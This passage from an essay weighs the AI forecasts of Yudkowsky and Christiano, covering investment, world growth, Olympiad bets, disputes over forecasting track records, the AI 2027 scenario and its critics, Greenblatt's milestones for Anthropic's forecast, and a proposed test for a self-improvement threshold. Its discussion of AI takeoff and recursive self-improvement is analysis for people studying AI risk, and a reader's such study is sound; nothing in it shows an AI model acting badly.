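Yudkowsky's doubt about investment now looks mistaken, although he had allowed that income might jump in some areas, including coding. Much of the revenue comes from chatbots and coding tools, which face few of the regulations that limit housebuilding or medicine. His general account of where AI could earn money has therefore proved more accurate than his expectation that the total would stay small.

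Christiano forecast investment by extrapolating from growing interest in AI, and his forecast has done well so far. But it can't show whether the money is going to the right project, so it doesn't settle his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that even if AI research received a trillion dollars, the decisive prototype could still come from a small project outside the mainstream.

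### World growth

Christiano thought the world would very likely have the year of 10% growth he had proposed betting on. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year in which output merely recovered from a pandemic. This was sensible, since world output grew by more than 6% in 2021 after shrinking the year before.

Christiano made a more precise offer in February 2022, in a comment under his post on the Olympiad prediction. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045, provided that both men felt automation was the cause. Yudkowsky would win once it was clear that the world would soon end, or that growth would soon accelerate too suddenly to leave time for four such years. Christiano said he would give a higher probability with a later deadline, but that this would make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

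Nothing like this growth has begun. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy had grown by 3.3% in 2025, and it forecast the same rate for 2026. These figures give little reason to favour either forecaster, because Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth right up to the end and Christiano didn't claim that the acceleration would come within five years. Ordinary growth alongside such heavy investment fits Yudkowsky's remark that he expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep AI spending from adding much to world output. But it is also consistent with Christiano's view so far, since new technologies usually take years to affect the whole economy.

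| Prediction | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Position in October 2026 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | Close to the earlier rate of progress | At first, a falsification of Christiano's view | Gain of perhaps fourfold; Yudkowsky conceded the point | Trend extrapolation, on one small benchmark |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | At least 16% | Happened in July 2025; one bit to Yudkowsky | Judgement about a young field, with little trend to extend |
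| AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | No figure | Did not happen | The same |
| Value of Codex | Under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | Stagnation or a leap would not greatly surprise him | Coding tools earn billions; growth much faster than doubling | Small starts and steady growth |
| Translation in 2024 | Good in real time, but earning little | No figure | Right about quality, too low on revenue | Extrapolation from current quality |
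| Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 | One in three | No figure | Did not happen | Knowledge of the industry |
| Nvidia falls relative to other AI companies | Yes, with a shrinking markup | No counter-prediction | Shares far ahead of TSMC's; margin higher | Whether competition quickly closes a valuable lead |
| Trillions in AI spending and revenue before takeoff | Expected | "Pretty darn prohibited" | Hundreds of billions in spending; revenue far behind | Whether investors act early |
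| A year of 10% world growth before catastrophe | Very likely | Possible, but more like Christiano's story | Growth near 3%; undecided | AI's effect on the economy before takeoff |
| Four such years in a row before 2045 (offered in February 2022) | 25% | No figure | Undecided | The same |

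## Whether declining to predict is legitimate or an evasion

Yudkowsky gave a probability for only one of the ten predictions that he and Christiano put on record. One reader of their exchange thought Yudkowsky was avoiding bets and making his theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky thought that he had tried to find disagreements and that the future is mostly hard to predict.

Declining to forecast the next few years isn't wrong in itself. But someone who declines may also claim that past events support his theory or refute somebody else's, or ask people to believe him. He needs to justify each of these separately, because a good reason for not forecasting doesn't justify any of them.

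### Making no forecast

Suppose an engineer inspects an old dam and finds that water is eroding its base. She is confident that the dam will fail if nobody repairs it, but she has no measurements of how fast the base is eroding. If the owner asks for the chance that it fails within five years, any number she gives will be little better than a guess. She can reasonably decline without evading the question, and the owner can still check her reasons by looking at the base. She does give up a chance to show that her judgement is good.

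*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), by a LessWrong user called Jotto, discusses several reasons Yudkowsky gave for not putting dates on advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought naming particular years was a harmful habit and feared any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He also worried that such dates would affect people's mental health. Jotto replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know how good his intuitions were without testing them. Jotto also doubted the concern about mental health, since Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed. These are good replies, but they show only that Yudkowsky would have gained from making forecasts, which he didn't owe to anyone.

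Yudkowsky had also looked for disagreements. In a comment on Christiano's February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he stressed that they had settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several other events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. These included ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year and the world economy doubling in four years before the end of the world. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much.

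Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to finding another disagreement, this time about romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if the chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely. But he worried that a restricted form of self-driving might earn $10 billion in a lightly regulated niche with existing technology, and they never agreed on terms for a bet.

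Yudkowsky was content for each of them to sketch the future he expected, so that people could check in five years who had sounded right. Christiano wanted numbers, and said he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by "wouldn't be especially surprised". The phrase could mean a probability of 5% or 50%. If Christiano gave an event 2% and it happened, that would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.5 if he had meant 5%, and by a factor of 25 if he had meant 50%.

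### Claiming credit for the past

Jotto compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is coming in the markets and that nobody can know when a recession will start. Whenever prices fall, the pundit reminds everyone that he saw trouble ahead. Refusing to name a date would be fine if he didn't take credit for predicting the falls. But his warning fits a fall in any month, and he never treats a month without one as evidence against it.

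Yudkowsky claimed that events since their 2008 debate had supported his views more than Hanson's, and that he had recognised the importance of advanced AI earlier than most people in effective altruism, a movement to find the best ways of doing good. He also credited two other people with bold, correct predictions. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had predicted that deep learning would work and that he could use it to master Go. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had predicted that just building larger networks would produce something like GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both had acted on their predictions, and other people would have noticed if they had failed.

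Yudkowsky's claim about Hanson has some basis, because both men published their arguments in 2008 and anyone can reread them. But they gave few probabilities, so readers have to decide which passages count. Jotto pointed to a comment in which Christiano had reviewed the debate and found the result much less clear than Yudkowsky suggested.

AlphaGo is an awkward example for Yudkowsky to use because he has written that he wouldn't have predicted it, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its improvement. He could still deserve some credit. If he would have given AlphaGo's success a 10% chance and Hanson would have given it 2%, the success favours his view over Hanson's by a factor of five, although both would have thought it unlikely. But neither man recorded such a probability, and a comparison with Hanson wouldn't show that Yudkowsky had done better than Christiano.

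Christiano's demand that Yudkowsky claim no credit for events they would both have forecast is fair, and it applies to Christiano too. Christiano said that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano, unlike Amodei, hadn't publicly predicted GPT-3. Christiano did say he had made a fairly specific prediction that investment in AI would rise.

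### Saying that others were refuted

Yudkowsky's remark that people were "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and later systems was about other people's failures. One commenter tried to check it using Metaculus, whose forecasters tended to agree with Christiano about takeoff, but found too few relevant forecasts to tell whether it was right.

A critic has to know what a theory implies before saying that an event refuted it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had trouble telling what Christiano's view ruled out. He thought the EfficientZero paper falsified it, but later had to concede the point.

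Christiano thought these accusations obliged Yudkowsky to make a forecast. If the world was always full of jumps that surprised Christiano's model, as Yudkowsky seemed to be saying, Yudkowsky should have been able to accept Christiano's offer to bet. Yudkowsky said he couldn't follow the inference. He thought gradualists had been surprised in the past, but didn't see why that meant he should already know what to bet on.

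He was partly right. A passenger can see that the trains ran late all week without knowing when tomorrow's will arrive. But if she says the timetable is constantly wrong, she must expect it to be wrong tomorrow too. She can then say how many of the next twenty trains she expects to be late, even if she can't say which ones.

Christiano made a similar argument. If people usually find smooth measures only in hindsight, then many of the measures they name in advance should jump. Yudkowsky should therefore give a lower probability of smoothness than a gradualist does for any measure the gradualist expects to stay smooth, so Christiano could name some measures and they could compare probabilities. I think this is the strongest part of Christiano's case. Yudkowsky didn't have to predict a particular event, but someone who says that a rival theory keeps failing should be able to estimate roughly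 how often it will fail in the future.

Christiano also expressed regret, writing that betting might not be a good use of their time and that, if so, it had been "particularly bad" of him to claim the epistemic high ground. He explained that he had found Yudkowsky's commentary on his essay condescending and had wanted a way to show that it was wrong. A reader of the log by Christiano and colleagues thought Christiano was offering Yudkowsky a reasonable choice, which was to stop treating AlphaGo as a track record in his favour or to offer bets on similar things to come.

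### What counts as a track record

Jotto thought that forecasters should get credit only for predictions that they publish beforehand and word clearly enough for people to agree on the outcome. The predictions must also include probabilities, and forecasters must make enough predictions to rule out luck or cherry-picking. By these standards, neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had a track record on AI in 2021.

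Jotto's best example was Yudkowsky mocking Metaculus forecasters for slowly updating in "excruciatingly predictable" directions that he had foreseen years earlier. Anyone can enter forecasts on Metaculus, so if Yudkowsky knew which way its estimate would move, he could easily have proved it by entering his own number and waiting. He was claiming to be more accurate than named forecasters on a question that was still open, and he can't defend that claim by saying that the future is hard to predict.

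Jotto did praise Yudkowsky for a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can benefit from the bet even if the world ends. But we can't infer much from these terms about how likely Yudkowsky thought that was. Someone who could earn about 5.5% a year above inflation would break even on the bet even if they were certain the world wouldn't end.

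Some people told Jotto that short-term questions can't show how good a person's long-term judgement is. Jotto asked them to imagine two groups, one well calibrated on three-year questions about AI (when they say 70%, they are right about 70% of the time) and one not. Both groups might do no better than chance on thirty-year questions, but if anybody did better, Jotto expected them to come from the calibrated group. That is plausible, but Jotto gave no data on how strongly three-year success predicts thirty-year success. If the link is weak, even a perfect short-term record would be a weak reason to trust someone's forecasts about takeoff.

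A month later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which collected examples of what he considered Yudkowsky's overconfidence. Jotto shared it approvingly. Bensinger complained of a double standard, because Jotto had insisted on numerical forecasts when Yudkowsky claimed a good record but did not object when Garfinkel used loosely worded old predictions to suggest that the record was mixed. Bensinger also found this narrow definition of a track record odd, since people would normally count both Linus Pauling's achievements in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C as part of his record.

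Jotto answered that if someone says he has been anticipating events well, people can fairly point out his mistakes, even if nobody can score them. Otherwise, Jotto argued, no one could ever criticise a pundit. Bensinger agreed that more numerical forecasts would have been useful, but guessed that even a hundred predictions of test scores from each influential person would make up only 1–10% of the evidence about how well that person reasons about advanced AI.

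Bensinger was right to want one standard for both sides, but this doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim to a good record. In 2022 he had almost no numerical forecasts to judge, and counting looser predictions means counting his failures as well as his successes. A reviewer of Jotto's post made the fairer complaint that it focused too much on Yudkowsky when few people in the same community had a significant forecasting record.

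### Asking to be believed

Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him. Yudkowsky has spent years explaining his reasons and has often warned against relying too much on authority. Someone who offers an argument doesn't need a forecasting record, because other people can examine the argument. They need evidence about the person's judgement only if they accept the conclusion without being able to check it.

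In practice, many people give weight to who is making a forecast as well as to the arguments for it. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's despairing April 2022 post contained few real arguments, yet it caused a strong reaction. He doubted that the same post would have had nearly as much effect if anyone else had written it.

Garfinkel's clearest examples were two of Yudkowsky's early predictions, both with dates. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology case was still relevant because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's current warning. He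 didn't consider it a typical youthful mistake, because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and devoted years to the danger.

These examples give us some reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, but we can't tell from them how often he is wrong. Garfinkel chose them to illustrate a bias and said a complete survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he formed his impression while reading old documents, then picked the examples that came to mind. He also conceded that he hadn't properly supported his main claim, that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other clever person who has thought about AI for a long time.

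Ngo objected strongly to that claim. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people like him were worth listening to mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously, and much less for their exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that being unusually original doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually reliable.

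Shah gave an example in which the probabilities matter a great deal. Work on preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. If a funder thinks the chance of that is 99.99%, she should value the work at one ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth. If she thinks it is 95%, which one commenter guessed was closer to Yudkowsky's considered view, she should value the work at one-twentieth, and if she thinks it is 50%, she should value it at half.

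Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook a share of the funder's money, instead of using his number to revalue everything else. This seems reasonable for someone dividing up a large budget, but it also means not accepting Yudkowsky's near-certainty. People can take his idea seriously without any forecasts from him, but to accept a figure like 99.99% on his word, they need much better evidence of his judgement than he has given.

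### Dated steps from a causal model

Yudkowsky's difficulty might come from his kind of theory, since a model of causes needn't include a timetable, but some people do derive dates from such models. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three other writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to automate its own development. It includes a multiplier for the speed of research. A multiplier of two means that a month of work with AI's help improves methods as much as two months without it. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, and each advance then speeds up the next.

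The authors could therefore check their scenario against events, and did so in early 2026. They estimated that progress on its numerical measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of its other predictions to be on schedule. At 65%, a year of real progress covers about eight months of the scenario. They were assessing their own predictions, but Ryan Greenblatt, an outsider, had reached a similar conclusion. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), he estimated that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario.

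Publishing a model also lets other people look for mistakes in it. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist called titotal criticised the calculations behind *AI 2027*, particularly a version in which each doubling of the length of task that AI can do takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the length of task becomes infinite at that point.

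On this accelerating curve, a forecaster would get a fairly early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. An AI that can do one-hour tasks would reach tasks that take a working month in about 24 months. An AI that could do only one-second tasks would get there in 39 months, just 15 months later. If every doubling took four and a half months, the gap would be 53 months. The authors accepted some of titotal's criticisms and published a new model in December 2025.

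*AI 2027* shows that a theory of self-improvement can produce forecasts that people can grade. The grades so far provide little evidence for or against the theory, because the predictions for 2025 cover a period before AI was supposed to speed up research very much. Someone could have done well on those predictions by extending existing trends, without believing the theory.

### Working back from the end

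Greenblatt used *AI 2027* to derive milestones for Anthropic's forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The company gave few predictions for the time in between. Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but Greenblatt believed this hadn't come true and thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of progress anyway.

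He first specified what powerful AI would have to be able to do, including running AI research with almost no human help. He would count the forecast as false if AI clearly couldn't do any of these things by July 2027. He then judged that *AI 2027* reaches the same level of ability in September 2027.

In October 2025, AI was four months behind the scenario, at the point *AI 2027* reaches in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from there to powerful AI in September 2027. But if Anthropic was right and powerful AI arrived at the start of March 2027, only about 16 months remained, so events would have to take about 60% as long as in the scenario. Superhuman programmers, who arrive six months before powerful AI in *AI 2027*, would then arrive about three and a half months before it. Greenblatt filled in the earlier steps by assuming that progress would be fairly smooth and would gradually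 speed up.

| Date | Speed of research engineers, compared with working without AI | Tasks at the company that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half of an engineer's time |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI automates research engineering | Practically all engineering |
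| February 2027 | AI automates AI research | Practically all AI research |

The table makes it easier to see how bold Anthropic's forecast was. Going from one day to two weeks in three months takes more than three doublings, or about one every 27 days, while METR's fastest estimate was one every 89 days. Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%, and he expected December 2026 to look like the table's March row.

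He also said in advance that he would raise his estimate from 6% to about 15% if the June milestones came true. He thought that if 2026 went as he expected, Anthropic should admit it had been wrong and put more weight on measured trends.

By one measure, AI has moved faster than Greenblatt expected. He guessed that the tasks AI can handle inside a company are about half as long as those it can handle in METR's tests. In May 2026, METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which would correspond to at least eight hours of company work, or a working day. That is close to the schedule he had derived for Anthropic and well ahead of his own. But his conversion was a guess, and the estimate doesn't show whether engineers were working 1.8 times as fast. The June milestone is even harder to check, because two weeks of company work would correspond to about 160 hours on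 METR's tests, ten times the length at which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

Greenblatt's method is harder to apply to Yudkowsky's theory. Greenblatt could fill in the steps because he assumed that Anthropic didn't expect a sudden breakthrough, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that AI may cross a threshold with little warning. But a threshold can have measurable signs before it is crossed. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron added from outside led to a total of 2 neutrons when the multiplication factor k was 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so his team could tell that they were approaching the threshold as they added uranium.

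Researchers could look for something similar in AI by giving an AI one improvement made by people, letting it work on itself, and measuring how much further improvement it adds before it stops. If k rises gradually, they should see the total grow to twice the original improvement, then ten times, before any AI keeps improving itself without stopping. If a single design change takes k from 0.5 to 1.1, they will not see this gradual growth first.

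Yudkowsky could say how likely he thinks each case is without giving dates. Suppose he gave a 20% chance that people will see a tenfold effect before any takeoff, and Christiano gave 90%. Seeing such an effect before takeoff would favour Christiano by a factor of 4.5. A takeoff without one would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of eight, though that evidence might come too late to matter. Agreeing on how to measure the effect would be difficult, but it wouldn't require agreeing on when takeoff will happen.

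Yudkowsky had begun something like this. In November 2021 he wrote that he was trying to describe the next five years on the assumption that the world would start to end in 2025, which his model didn't rule out. He added that long pieces took stamina and that he had been tired. If the events in such a description didn't happen, that would be evidence against an end starting in 2025, but not against his theory unless he had also said which events must come before the end, whenever it starts.
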